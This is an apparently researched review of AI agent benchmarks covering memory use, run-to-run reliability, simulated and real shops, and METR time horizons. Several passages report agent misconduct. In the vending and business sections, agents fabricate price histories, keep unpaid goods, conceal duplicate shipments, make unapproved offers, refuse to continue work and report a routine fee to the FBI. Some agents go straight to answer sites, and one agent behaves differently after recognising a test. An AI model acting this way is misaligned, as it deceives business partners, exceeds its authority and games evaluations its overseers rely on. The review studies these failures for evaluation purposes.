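*Memorizing Who, Knowing How* (Qin, Zhang et al., 2026) tested assistants that serve the same user over 25 sessions. Given the correct memories, the assistant answered 99.3% of questions about them and completed 83.9% of tasks that required using other software and 77.4% of those that required producing a file. Given a long history instead, it completed only 21.5% and 30.3% of these tasks, respectively. Most of the failures with the long history therefore came from not having the right facts at hand, which a better workflow could fix. The 16% to 23% of tasks that failed even with the correct memories include ordinary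 mistakes with tools as well as poor use of the facts.

In *Know It, Act on It*, Feng, Ma and Chersoni (2026) tested separately whether models could recall 1,000 user preferences and whether they acted on them. If a user had mentioned hay fever, one test asked about allergies and another asked for a spring picnic plan without mentioning allergies. The best of 16 systems, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the full history, acted on only about two thirds of the preferences it could recall. This may understate its ability, because an answer passed only if it took the preference into account better than the same model's answer without any memory. A suitable picnic plan would fail if the plan made without memory happened to suit the user equally well.

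The researchers then tested two fixes on 722 cases in which a system using GPT-4o-mini had recalled a preference but not acted on it. Supplying the right part of the old conversation fixed 31% of them, and stating the preference in one plain sentence fixed another 53%. The remaining 16% failed even with the plain sentence. GPT-4o-mini dates from 2024, so these shares are a poor guide to current models, but the method would work on any model.

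Repeating a memory more prominently before the decision could also make errors worse when the model should disregard it. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) includes tasks in which a memory conflicts with other evidence, and some of them require the model to set the memory aside. In three memory systems, 61% to 62% of all errors occurred after the system had found the relevant memory.

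## Benchmarks that run the same task many times

A benchmark usually gives an agent each task once and reports the share it solves. Suppose two agents both score 50%. The first always solves the same half of the tasks and fails the rest, while the second has an even chance of solving any task on each run. Pass^8, the average chance of solving a task in all eight of eight runs, is 50% for the first agent and 0.4% for the second.

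An agent can be consistent on some tasks and inconsistent on others, even when its overall score is stable. In *AgentLens* (2026), a test of coding agents, the mid-range model GLM-5.1 attempted 32 cases five times each. Its overall score varied little between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.94 on a 100-point scale. But it passed only 15 cases every time, failed one every time, and had mixed results on the other 16.

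### Twelve measures of reliability

Engineers in aviation and nuclear power don't judge a system by its average performance alone. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, adapted four of their concerns to AI agents and turned them into twelve measures, each running from 0 to 1:

| Dimension | Measures |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Same outcome on every run; same kinds of action; same order of actions; similar cost and time |
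| Robustness | Success despite failing tools; despite changed data formats; despite rephrased instructions |
| Predictability | Calibration; discrimination; the Brier score, which combines the two |
| Safety | Share of tasks without a rule violation; mildness of the violations that do occur |

For outcome consistency, let $\hat p_t$ be the share of runs of task $t$ that succeed. Over $T$ tasks, the score is

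$$C = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(2\hat p_t-1)^2.$$

With five runs, a task contributes 1 if all runs succeed or all fail, 0.36 if they split four to one, and 0.04 if they split three to two. The agent that always solves the same half of the tasks scores 1, while the random agent scores about 0.2 on average because five coin tosses often come out lopsided. The random agent's score would approach zero only with many more runs, so using few runs makes erratic agents look a little more consistent than they are.

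Robustness to rephrasing is the accuracy on reworded instructions divided by the accuracy on the originals, capped at 1. An agent whose accuracy drops from 60% to 48% on reworded instructions scores 0.8.

The agent states its confidence $c_i$ that it has solved task $i$, and $y_i$ is 1 if it has and 0 if it hasn't. The Brier score over $T$ tasks is $1-\frac{1}{T}\sum_i (c_i-y_i)^2$. If an agent claims 90% confidence, its squared error is 0.81 on a task it failed and 0.01 on one it solved.

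The safety score is $1-(1-S_{\text{comp}})(1-S_{\text{harm}})$, where $S_{\text{comp}}$ is the share of tasks without a violation and $1-S_{\text{harm}}$ is the average severity of the violations. On airline customer-service tasks, Princeton University's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)* lists an $S_{\text{comp}}$ of 0.36 and an $S_{\text{harm}}$ of 0.30 for this small 2024 model, which gives a safety score of 0.55. Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* lists 0.95 and 0.38, which gives 0.97.

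The overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and the Brier score. Rabanser and colleagues leave out safety because an average could hide a rare disaster.

### Accuracy rose more than reliability

The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used 165 of the 466 questions in GAIA, which require web searches, files and several steps of reasoning. They also used the airline tasks in τ-bench, in which the agent talks to a customer and changes bookings or issues refunds under the company's rules. Each model attempted each task five times. The researchers also had a model rephrase every instruction in five ways, and they made tools fail with 20% probability. They switched off random word choice where they could, so some of the remaining variation came from causes as small as rounding differences on a busy server.

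The same Princeton University group maintains the *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which averages results from the two benchmarks. Claude 3 Haiku has an accuracy of 16.7% and a reliability of 0.69. The most accurate model has an accuracy of 80.0% and a reliability of 0.85.

Reliability started much closer to its maximum, so it is fairer to compare how much of the remaining gap each one closed than to compare the raw gains of 63 points and 0.16. The error rate fell by three quarters, from 83% to 20%, while the shortfall in reliability fell by half, from 0.31 to 0.15.

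Most of that gain in reliability came from the Brier score, which tends to rise with accuracy even if an agent gets no better at predicting when it will fail. An agent that reported 90% confidence on every task would score 0.32 if it were right 16.7% of the time and 0.83 if it were right 80% of the time. The two models' actual scores were 0.43 and 0.81. Consistency, which doesn't rise with accuracy in this way, rose only from 0.72 to 0.77. But the overall score doesn't reflect a large improvement in safety. Claude 3 Haiku broke a rule in 64% of the airline tasks, and GPT-5.2 did so in 5%.

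The newest models on the tracker include GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all of which have stronger successors by now. Princeton University's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 gives it an accuracy of 79.5% on the airline tasks and a reliability of 0.89, compared with 60.3% and 0.81 for GPT-5.2. On GAIA, the group found GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 no more reliable than their predecessors. The scores below come from Princeton University's *Benchmark* page for GAIA:

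| GAIA | Claude 3 Haiku | GPT-5.5 | Most accurate of the 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 12.9% | 62.8% | 79.2% |
| Overall reliability | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Outcome consistency | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| Calibration | 0.38 | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| Discrimination | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.57 |
| Robustness to rephrasing | 0.66 | 0.91 | 0.88 |

Claude 3 Haiku ties with the most accurate model on outcome consistency because it fails most tasks every time, and consistent failure scores as high as consistent success. A user may care more about whether an agent that has succeeded once will succeed again. If accuracy $A$ and consistency $C$ come from the same five runs, the chance that two different runs of a task both succeed is $A-\frac{5}{16}(1-C)$. Dividing by $A$ gives the chance of a second success after a first, which is about 60% for Claude 3 Haiku, 80% for GPT-5.5 and 94% for the most accurate model.

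By that standard, repeatability has improved a lot. The finding that it barely improved depends on counting consistent failure as reliable. That makes sense for an operator who wants to know what to expect, but less sense for one who wants the work done. Rabanser and colleagues designed their measures so that better accuracy would not automatically raise them.

*New Paper*, by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan, reported outcome consistency between 30% and 75%, but those figures are out of date because the original formula gave zero to every task with mixed results. With the corrected formula, the averages over both benchmarks range from 55% to 87%.

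### Confidence that is right on average

Discrimination measures how well an agent's stated confidence separates its successes from its failures. It is the chance that a randomly chosen success had a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen failure, so guessing scores 0.5. An agent that states 80% confidence on every task and solves 80% of them is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for deciding which results to check because it is the same for successes and failures.

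Calibration has improved much more than discrimination. From Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.5, calibration on GAIA rose from 0.38 to 0.88, while discrimination rose only from 0.73 to 0.76. The most accurate model scored 0.57 on discrimination, close to guessing. On the airline tasks, discrimination has generally improved, but from a low level. Dropping the lowest-confidence answers on those tasks raised accuracy no more than dropping answers at random, except for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7, which did somewhat better.

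The researchers asked each agent for a number after it had finished, and an ordinary customer can do little more than that. A separate checking model might do better, but a firm can't yet expect its furnishing agent to flag the one order in forty that breaks the budget.

Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, and sometimes less. Princeton University's *Key Findings* suggests that larger models have more ways to approach a task, so their runs differ more. Small models could also be more consistent partly because they fail repeatedly. Agents tended to take the same kinds of action on every run, but in a different order.

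### Everyday tasks with current models

*ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) tested much newer models on 100 everyday tasks, based on the most common kinds of request among over 10 million that people had sent to AI assistants. In one task, the agent has to choose a restaurant that everyone in a group can reach, afford and eat at. Most tasks come with well over a hundred files, some outdated or contradictory. The agent passes only if it meets every requirement for correctness and safety.

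The December revision covers 19 models and 84,600 attempts, up from 12 models and 53,100 attempts in the first version in November. Almost every model ran in five workflows, including Claude Code and Codex, at three levels of reasoning effort, with three attempts at each task.

GPT-6 Astra had the highest average at 62.5%, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 at 61.9%, so the two best agents failed nearly four times in ten. The best result at a single effort level was 66.4%, by GPT-6.2 Astra at its highest setting. *CoworkerBench* (2026), which tests agents as members of a simulated organization, reports similar figures for GPT-6.2 Astra. The single-run score in *CoworkerBench* covers all tasks, and the other two scores cover the 94 tasks with three scored runs.

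| Agent and test | One run | At least one of three | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| All agents, ShellBench | 42.9% | 59.9% | 26.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra, ShellBench | 62.5% | 75.1% | 48.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, CoworkerBench | 68.2% | 84.0% | 50.0% |
| Imaginary agent with a 62.5% chance on every task | 62.5% | 94.7% | 24.4% |

GPT-6 Astra passed about half of the tasks in all three runs, failed a quarter in all three, and had mixed results on the rest. It is therefore closer to the agent that always solves the same tasks than to the one that succeeds at random. An operator could learn a good deal about when to trust it, but its results on about a quarter of the tasks would still be unpredictable.

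Overall, the workflow mattered less than the model. The typical gap between the best and worst model in the same workflow was 47.9 points, and the typical gap between workflows for the same model was 8.3. Among the five strongest models, however, the gap between models was only 7.9 points and the gap between workflows was 9.6, so choosing the right workflow matters about as much as choosing the right model from that group.

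Of the attempts that met every correctness requirement, 11.2% failed at least one safety requirement. The safety requirements include keeping private information out of an email reply.

### Tasks with more than one good result

Many everyday requests have no single right answer. If someone wants a bag under $75 for a full day's hiking, several products will do, and the list changes with prices and stock. *EverydayBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore fixed the requirements for 77 tasks in advance and let agents choose their own results. A grading model checked the agents' claims against the web pages they cited and scored each part of the result from 1 to 5. To pass, an agent needed at least 85% overall and no part below 3.

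Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 tied for first at 55%, and only 32% of all runs passed. The benchmark has one scored run per task, so it can't show how often an agent would repeat a success. When the researchers ran three agents again 30 days later, the ranking stayed the same.

Their study of failures compared four high-scoring agents with six cheap ones and found that the stronger agents were better at finding what mattered but only slightly better at reporting it. The cheap agents lost 12.6 points per 100 graded parts by failing to look into something the user needed, while the strong ones lost 7.5. For failing to report something they had looked into, the cheap agents lost 9.6 points and the strong ones 9.0. For example, GPT-6.1 Sol discovered that the official wage figures for software developers also included testers, but left this out of the table and summary it delivered. Some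 of these facts may have been too minor to report, and most of the strong agents' deductions were only one point out of five.

### Faulty tasks and faulty grading

Some failures result from errors in the benchmark. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, including wrong answer keys, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26. Removing the faulty tasks raised accuracy considerably and improved calibration, because an agent that solves a task but is marked wrong looks overconfident. It did not reliably improve consistency, which is expected because a wrong answer key causes the same correct result to be marked wrong on every run. Wrong answer keys can therefore explain a low success rate much better than results that change from run to run.

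GAIA's correct answers were available to the agents in a file beside the task and on public websites, and some agents went straight to those sites. The Princeton group has closed these loopholes.

Unlike a wrong answer key, an erratic grader can make a consistent agent look inconsistent. ShellBench uses GPT-6.1 Sol, one of the models it tests, as its grader. Koc and colleagues had people check a sample of the grader's verdicts on single requirements, and these reviewers confirmed 186 of 198 passes but only 64 of 80 failures. A typical task has seven or eight requirements, and one wrong verdict can change the task's result in either direction. The researchers didn't compare grades for whole attempts, so it is hard to tell how much of the variation comes from the grader.

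Strict grading also lowers the scores. In the restaurant task, 828 of 846 attempts chose the right place, but only 220 passed, and 518 failed solely because they did not name all the files behind the choice. The request had asked for those files, so these answers were incomplete, even though they chose the right restaurant.

### Variety, ambiguity and human performance

Doing the same job differently each time can sometimes be reasonable. A programmer may write the tests before the code one day and after it the next. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest leaving the measures of action and order out of the score where variety is welcome. Outcome consistency avoids the problem as long as the grader accepts every good result. Huang and colleagues designed their benchmark to accept every good result, and the best agents still failed 45% of the tasks.

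Vague instructions can also cause an agent to succeed on some runs of a task and fail on others. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) ran agents repeatedly on desktop tasks and found that reliability depended on how clearly the task was specified and how much the agent's behavior varied. They recommend letting agents ask questions when a request is unclear. Most benchmarks don't allow that, so they may understate what an agent could do with a person available to answer.

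These benchmarks compare models only with one another, so they don't show whether an office worker would pass the same tasks more consistently. That would be hard to test, because a person remembers the task the second time, and giving it to eight different people measures the differences between them. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan think that high-stakes autonomous work needs a success rate between 99.9% and 99.999%. Many people would probably miss that target too, but organizations have long experience with human mistakes and have built checks around them.

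### Running it again

An agent that fails one run in three may still be useful if someone can run it again and keep the good result. *When Agents Fail* (2026) reports that the best of four runs beat the average in all 76 combinations of model and workflow. The best of four can never be below the average, so the size of the gap matters more than the count. The gap reached 19.4 points for one combination on a set of software repairs. To gain those points, the user needs a way to tell which run was best. Tests can often identify the best run for code, but the discrimination scores suggest that the agent's own confidence usually can't.

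Repeating a task doesn't help when an agent always fails it. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) includes 18 analytical tasks in its "divert" category. Claude Sonnet 5 failed all of them on all three attempts, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved only 11% of them even once. Both would score well on outcome consistency for these tasks, and the operator would at least know to give the tasks to someone else.

A failed run can also do damage before anyone checks it. GPT-6.2 Astra passed some runs and failed others on 32 of the CoworkerBench tasks, and on 16 of those a failing run did something the agent was not supposed to do. For example, some runs made an advertiser an offer that nobody had approved, and a later successful run would not undo that.

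How much these failures matter therefore depends on whether someone can check the agent's output before it takes effect. The furnishing firm could ask for four shopping lists, compare them with the budget and throw three away, but it could not let the agent place four sets of orders. An agent that runs a business for months also cannot go back to an earlier state. Rabanser and colleagues make a similar distinction between agents that assist a person and agents that act alone. They argue that coding assistants spread widely despite their mistakes because a programmer reviews the code before it takes effect.

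## Agents running a business for months

If an agent running a business overpays for stock in March, it has less cash in April. Researchers test how agents handle such lasting consequences by having them run shops for months, mostly in simulation. They call an agent's ability to keep pursuing its goal over that time *coherence*. A coherent agent can still be bad at business, for example if it restocks every day but chooses the wrong products.

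### A simulated vending machine

Andon Labs, a company that tests how agents run businesses, released an early simulation of this kind, *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025). The agent starts with $500 and a vending machine that costs $2 a day to operate. It emails wholesalers, searches the web, and checks its stock and bank balance. A sub-agent does the physical work of filling the machine, collecting the cash and changing the prices. A language model writes the wholesalers' replies, and a formula calculates daily sales from prices, the weather and the day of the week.

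Each of these jobs is easy, but the agent has to keep doing them for up to 2,000 messages. Its context holds only the last 30,000 tokens of its history, but it can save notes elsewhere. Its score is its net worth at the end, counting unsold stock at its wholesale price.

All the models in this first test are long out of date, so their scores are of historical interest only. Each model had five runs, and one person played for five hours:

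| Operator | Average net worth | Worst run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 |
| One person | $844 | (only one run) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's average was more than twice the person's result. In its best run, it tracked each product's daily sales and found that it sold more on weekends, but in at least one run it sold nothing.

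### A delivery that hadn't arrived

Many of the collapses began the same way. The agent ordered goods and received an email with the expected delivery date. On the morning of that date, it assumed the goods had arrived and told the sub-agent to put them in the machine. The goods did not come until later that day, so the sub-agent reported an error. The agent could have checked the stock again a few hours later, but it treated the error as a crisis.

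In Sonnet's shortest run, the agent declared the business closed after such an error. When the $2 daily fee kept leaving its account, it reported the charge to the FBI as a cybercrime and then refused to continue. Claude 3.5 Haiku threatened a supplier with legal action over goods the supplier had delivered. In o3-mini's worst run, the agent began writing its commands as ordinary text, which had no effect, and continued for about 1,300 messages.

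Running out of context does not seem to explain why agents collapse, so a larger window or better notes may not prevent it. Backlund and Petersson compared the average day on which each model's context filled up with the average day on which it stopped selling, and found a correlation of only 0.167 across nine models. On average, Sonnet kept selling for 51 days after its context had filled, while Haiku stopped 24 days before. In a separate test with GPT-4o mini, agents that could see 60,000 tokens did worse than those that could see 10,000.

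Nine averages are limited evidence, and a late collapse could still come from lost facts, since a full context keeps dropping old text. The typical collapse is better evidence because the agent almost certainly still had the delivery email in context. The email was only a few days old, and Sonnet's context took about 50 days to fill. The agent drew the wrong conclusion from the email and then failed to recover from a small mistake.

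### Dishonest suppliers and a full year

In November 2025, Andon Labs released a harder version of the benchmark. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI benchmarks, it adds suppliers who try to cheat the agent, late or failed deliveries, and customers who demand refunds. The business runs for a full simulated year, and the agent is scored only on the money in its account at the end.

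In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led the leaderboard of Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* with an average of $15,515 (±$1,074) over five runs. Claude Opus 5 averaged $11,182 (±$2,094). Astra's runs were typically within about 7% of its average if the ± figures are standard deviations, or about 15% if they are standard errors. Either way, Astra was far steadier than the models of early 2025, some of which made several times their starting money in one run and nothing in the next.

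Three more models followed later that month. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports averages of $14,428 for GPT-6 Sol, $10,537 for Grok 4.7 and $9,235 for Claude Opus 5.5.

Andon Labs estimates that a strong strategy could earn about $63,000 in the year, four times Astra's result, but it didn't have anyone play to test this. That is about $173 a day, whereas the person in the original test made about $5 a day, though as a beginner and under different rules. Astra could clearly have earned more, but the estimate doesn't show how a skilled person would do.

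Andon Labs also judges that the best models no longer struggle with coherence and now differ in how well they negotiate and set prices. The rankings fit this view. Claude Opus 4.8 did so much worse than Opus 4.7 that Andon Labs suspected a fault in the benchmark. In the conference talk *Vending-Bench*, which shares the paper's title, co-founder Petersson (2026) attributes the drop to Anthropic having removed a part of the training meant to develop business skills. Nobody has tested this explanation separately. If it is correct, a model can lose a lot of money in this benchmark without having become worse at long tasks in general.

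Claude Fable 5.2 came second on ShellBench, which tests everyday tasks, but twelfth on the test of running a vending machine for a year. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), drawing on Andon Labs' posts, reports that the model knew it was in a test and remembered the sales formula from the paper. It suspected that supplier bankruptcies and customer complaints were traps. It placed orders too small to qualify for wholesale prices and haggled weakly. Its result may therefore partly reflect how it behaves when it suspects a test. It might be less cautious when running a real shop, or just as cautious for other reasons.

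Cheating can also raise the final balance. Opus 5.5 made up price histories to use against suppliers, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for, and Grok 4.7 had a written policy of concealing duplicate shipments. Following such a policy all year takes coherence, so a high score can reflect both good planning and conduct an owner wouldn't want. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), a similar year-long simulation, scores negotiation, fraud avoidance, cash flow and other abilities separately, which makes it easier to see where the money comes from.

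### A year of running an online store

*MerchantBench* (Shi, Tao and colleagues, July 2026) gives a less favorable picture of coherence. The simulation uses data from the Chinese wholesale platform 1688 on 98,843 real products, with a year of demand for each. The agent starts with RMB 2,000 in cash and a RMB 1,000 deposit, and can offer up to 50 products at a time. It gets a turn every 12 simulated hours, or 730 turns in the year.

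The store holds no stock. When a customer orders, the store pays a supplier immediately but receives the customer's money only some time after delivery. Refunds, bad reviews and most fines also come later. Fast sales can therefore use up the agent's cash before any revenue arrives, and a product that sells well in its first week may turn out weeks later to be a bad choice. Bad outcomes also lower the store's rating, which reduces demand for all its products.

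Eight models each ran the store three times in each of two workflows, for a total of 48 runs. The ReAct workflow is a minimal loop, while Hermes adds planning, code and memory. For comparison, three people with no experience of online selling also ran the store, as did a simple script that removes products that don't sell or have supplier problems and fills the gaps from a daily market report.

| Operator | Final assets (RMB) | Orders | Turns used in the least active 30 days |
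|---|---|---|---|
| Three people | 217,610 | 9,442 | 100% |
| Qwen3.7-Max, Hermes | 59,460 | 1,929 | 22% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Hermes | 52,930 | 3,251 | 66% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ReAct | 40,890 | 996 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, Hermes | 35,560 | 1,808 | 32% |
| Simple script | 24,480 | 1,605 | 100% |

Every combination of model and workflow made money on average, but the best one, which used Qwen3.7-Max, ended with only 27.3% of the people's average assets. Its results also varied widely across its three runs, with a standard deviation of 55% of its average, compared with 3% for GPT-5.6 Sol in ReAct.

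The last column of the table measures persistence, which is one part of coherence. The script, which never stops working but has no judgment, beat six of the 16 combinations. GPT-5.6 Sol in ReAct was almost as persistent as the script and earned two thirds more, presumably because it made better choices, but it earned less than a fifth of what the people did. Persistence alone evidently increases earnings, but most of the gap between the models and the people has other causes.

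### Consequences the agents missed

Some agents didn't act on bad news that arrived late. In the runs that Shi and colleagues examined, DeepSeek-V4-Pro kept products on sale unchanged after customers demanded refunds, and Qwen3.7-Plus kept a risky product to observe it further. GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K2.6 traced the bad orders to the product responsible and replaced it. The people did this too, and they searched for a similar product so they would keep the old one's customers.

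This can't be the main reason for the gap, however. About 12.5% of the people's orders went wrong, compared with 9.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol in Hermes and 15.7% for Qwen3.7-Max. The people also had a lower profit margin than Qwen3.7-Max, but they earned more because they sold almost five times as much.

They sold more partly because they changed what they offered. As their cash grew, they tried more expensive products and went back to cheaper, faster-selling ones when the results were disappointing. They also followed the seasons, and by December their products were in higher demand than about 80% of the catalog. Agents get no error message when they could be selling something better, and three of the models kept buying in much the same price range all year, even after they could afford more.

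Other runs did lose coherence. Qwen3.7-Max in ReAct used 68% of its turns in the first quarter and 23% in the last. On day 104, Kimi K2.6 concluded that its store could not recover, then did nothing in 355 of the remaining 523 turns. A wrong belief could also last for months. Claude Opus 4.8 inferred that if it removed weak products, their customers would buy the others, which is false in this simulation, and its range shrank from 47 products to three. Qwen3.7-Max misremembered day 285 as the end of the year and, with 83 days to go, stopped filling empty slots until the run continued past that date.

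These collapses are hard to reconcile with Andon Labs' view that the best models no longer struggle with coherence, since Opus 4.8 was a leading model when Shi and colleagues tested it. The workflow may be partly responsible. Both workflows had the model summarize long histories, which can lose facts, and average assets were 53% higher in Hermes than in ReAct. Andon Labs' view may also apply only to the very best models. GPT-5.6 Sol kept working all year in ReAct, and GPT-6 Astra came later and hasn't run this store. Three people are also too few to establish a human standard, although a standard based on beginners isn't demanding.

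### Real shops

Real customers are less predictable than simulated ones, and they notice when an agent is easy to fool. In Project Vend, which began in 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude run vending machines in offices. At a related kiosk at the *Wall Street Journal*, one agent acted as shopkeeper and another as chief executive. Futurism reports that the business started with $1,000 and bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish. Reporters there also talked it into giving away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

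Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) states that none of its agents had made a meaningful profit, even though its staff regularly intervened to help. The agents used their tools well and managed small jobs, but they planned poorly and often put pleasing customers ahead of profit. Petersson says that the machines had a difficult start but became workable about six months later, and that the company eventually considered them too easy.

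It moved on to a store in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm. The agents advertised jobs, interviewed applicants by phone and hired people to do the physical work. Barmann (2026) reports in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* that in August 2026 the agent running the store decided to fire an employee.

Neither business did well. Slides from Petersson's talk show that the store, run by a series of Claude models, took in $17,194 between early March and late June. The tokens alone cost $15,744. The store's bank balance fell from about $100,000 to $66,612, though much of the drop was due to rent, which wasn't the agent's fault.

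PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) described the café's first two weeks in May, when newspaper coverage was bringing in customers. By early June the agent, running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, had spent about $15,000 with suppliers and taken in $9,000, a loss of about $6,000 before fixed costs. When a customer claimed to have a 99% discount, the agent explained how to get the barista to apply it. Andon Labs then switched to GPT-5.5, which was much harder to fool, and the losses shrank somewhat. The publicity had faded by then, so the two periods are not a fair comparison of the models.

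GPT-5.5 made a subtler mistake when the team asked it to justify the café's opening hours. It went through the sales records and concluded that the hours were ideal because there had been no sales outside them, but the café had never been open at other times. The agent had found the right records and read them correctly. Better notes or a longer context would not have helped, because there was no data on demand at other hours. To get that data, the agent would have had to try different opening hours.

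The newest models have also tried to start their own businesses. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each launched five with $1,000 apiece and no human help. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that all 15 had lost money after 77 hours. Astra did best, with an average loss of $89 and no sales, so an agent that did nothing would have ranked first. A person's new business would probably also be losing money after three days, so the result is weak evidence of what these models could earn in a year.

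Real shops are also weak evidence because each one happens only once. Andon Labs has started to copy a real business at a chosen moment, with the agent's whole history, and continue the copy as a simulation. It tried this on a radio station run by Gemini that had played a Nazi marching song at a listener's request. In 25 replays per model, Grok 4.3 played the song more than 90% of the time and Gemini 3.5 Flash about half the time, while Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 never did. In some replays, Gemini noted the song's history and the need for care, then played it anyway.

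## Time horizons and tests of judgment

A simulated shop's final balance depends on how long an agent can keep working, but also on prices, haggling and luck. METR isolates the first factor by giving agents many unrelated tasks of different lengths and finding the length at which they start to fail. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) explains that METR chose length because agents seemed to have more trouble stringing many actions together than finding the skill or knowledge for any single step.

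### From human times to a horizon

The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each has written instructions and a program that scores the result. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, skilled professionals do the same tasks as fast as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed, so a task that three people complete in one, two and four hours counts as two hours long.

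An agent then attempts every task six times, and METR fits a logistic curve to its results:

$$\log\frac{p(t)}{1-p(t)} = \alpha - \beta \log_2 t$$

Here $p(t)$ is the chance of success on a task of length $t$, $\alpha$ reflects the agent's overall ability, and $\beta$ sets how quickly success declines as tasks get longer. The 50% and 80% horizons are the task lengths at which $p(t)$ equals 50% and 80%.

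GPT-5 is a useful historical example. When OpenAI released it in August 2025, METR put its horizons at 2 hours 17 minutes for 50% success and 25 minutes for 80%, as tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, noted at the time. Two crossings determine the whole curve. Each doubling of task length multiplied GPT-5's odds of success by about 0.57, which is a slower decline than a constant failure rate per minute would produce:

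| Task length | METR's curve for GPT-5 | Constant failure rate with the same 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 25 minutes | 80% | 88% |
| 1 hour | 66% | 74% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% | 50% |
| 4 hours 34 minutes | 36% | 25% |
| 9 hours 8 minutes | 24% | 6% |

GPT-5 did worse on short tasks, and better on long ones, than it would have with a constant failure rate. Its 80% time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time, was 0.18 times its 50% horizon, compared with 0.32 under a constant failure rate.

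The curve is a convenient summary, but it does not explain why agents fail. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applies METR's method to a collection of mathematical programming problems and warns that the resulting horizons depend on the human baseline and the type of task.

### Tasks that always succeed and tasks that always fail

METR found that, among tasks near GPT-5's time horizon that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, the model succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

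Differences in difficulty between tasks can produce both these thirds and the low ratio. Suppose GPT-5 had a constant failure rate on each task, but the rate was thirty times as high on half of the tasks as on the other half. To average 50% on tasks that take 2 hours 17 minutes, it would succeed 92% of the time on the easier half and 8% of the time on the harder half. Over six runs of each task, it would always succeed on about 30% of them, always fail on about 30%, and have mixed results on the remaining 40%. Its average success rate would be 80% on tasks that take about 26 minutes, almost the same as METR's figure of 25 minutes.

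The numbers in this example are invented, but they show that a wide spread of difficulty is enough to explain the ratio.

Other models show the same pattern. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, October 2026) reanalyzed METR's results for 26 models. A model's runs on a task all had the same outcome 83% of the time, compared with the roughly 60% expected if only task length mattered.

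A model can also solve some very long tasks without solving them reliably. According to *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, METR's suite had 19 software tasks estimated to take a person more than eight hours. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, solved 14 of them at least some of the time but only four reliably.

### What a horizon does not measure

A time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can complete by how long they take people, not by how long the agent can work on its own. Agents typically finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do.

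An eight-hour horizon also does not mean that an agent can replace someone for a working day. The people METR timed were new to each task, like freelancers on the first day of a contract, whereas most employees already know their project and its history. Most jobs also involve working with other people and producing results that no program can score. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of by automatic tests.

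METR doesn't count a collection of small jobs as one long task. It treats 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, and it applies the same rule to finding facts in a text of ten million words. In both cases, many people could share the work. A typical long task is repairing a complicated program in which each fix exposes another fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier fixes. A time horizon is therefore closer to a test of using information than the recall tests are, although it doesn't separate failures to use a fact from other mistakes.

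METR doesn't report 99% horizons. To measure them, it would need many more very short tasks, and a few faulty ones would distort the result. If one task in 50 had a broken scoring program that rejected every correct answer, even a perfect agent would average only 98%. METR expects high-reliability horizons to grow about as fast as the 50% and 80% horizons, since the trends for those two are very similar. Even if they do, they could start from a very low level.

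### Counting the people who failed

METR measures a task's length by averaging only the human attempts that succeeded. Suppose four people try a task, two finish in two and three hours, and two give up after six. METR then counts the task as about 2.4 hours long, even though only half the people finished it. An agent that succeeds half the time on this task is as reliable as the people, but the chart shows its result as a 50% success rate on something a person can do.

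*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, November 2026) recalculated the horizons with the failed attempts included. This increased the estimated human times for many tasks and raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. The human times are uncertain in other ways too. If they were all too high or too low by as much as one person typically differs from another, every horizon would be off by a factor of 2.3. The true value of a horizon measured at ten hours could then be 4.3 hours or 23 hours.

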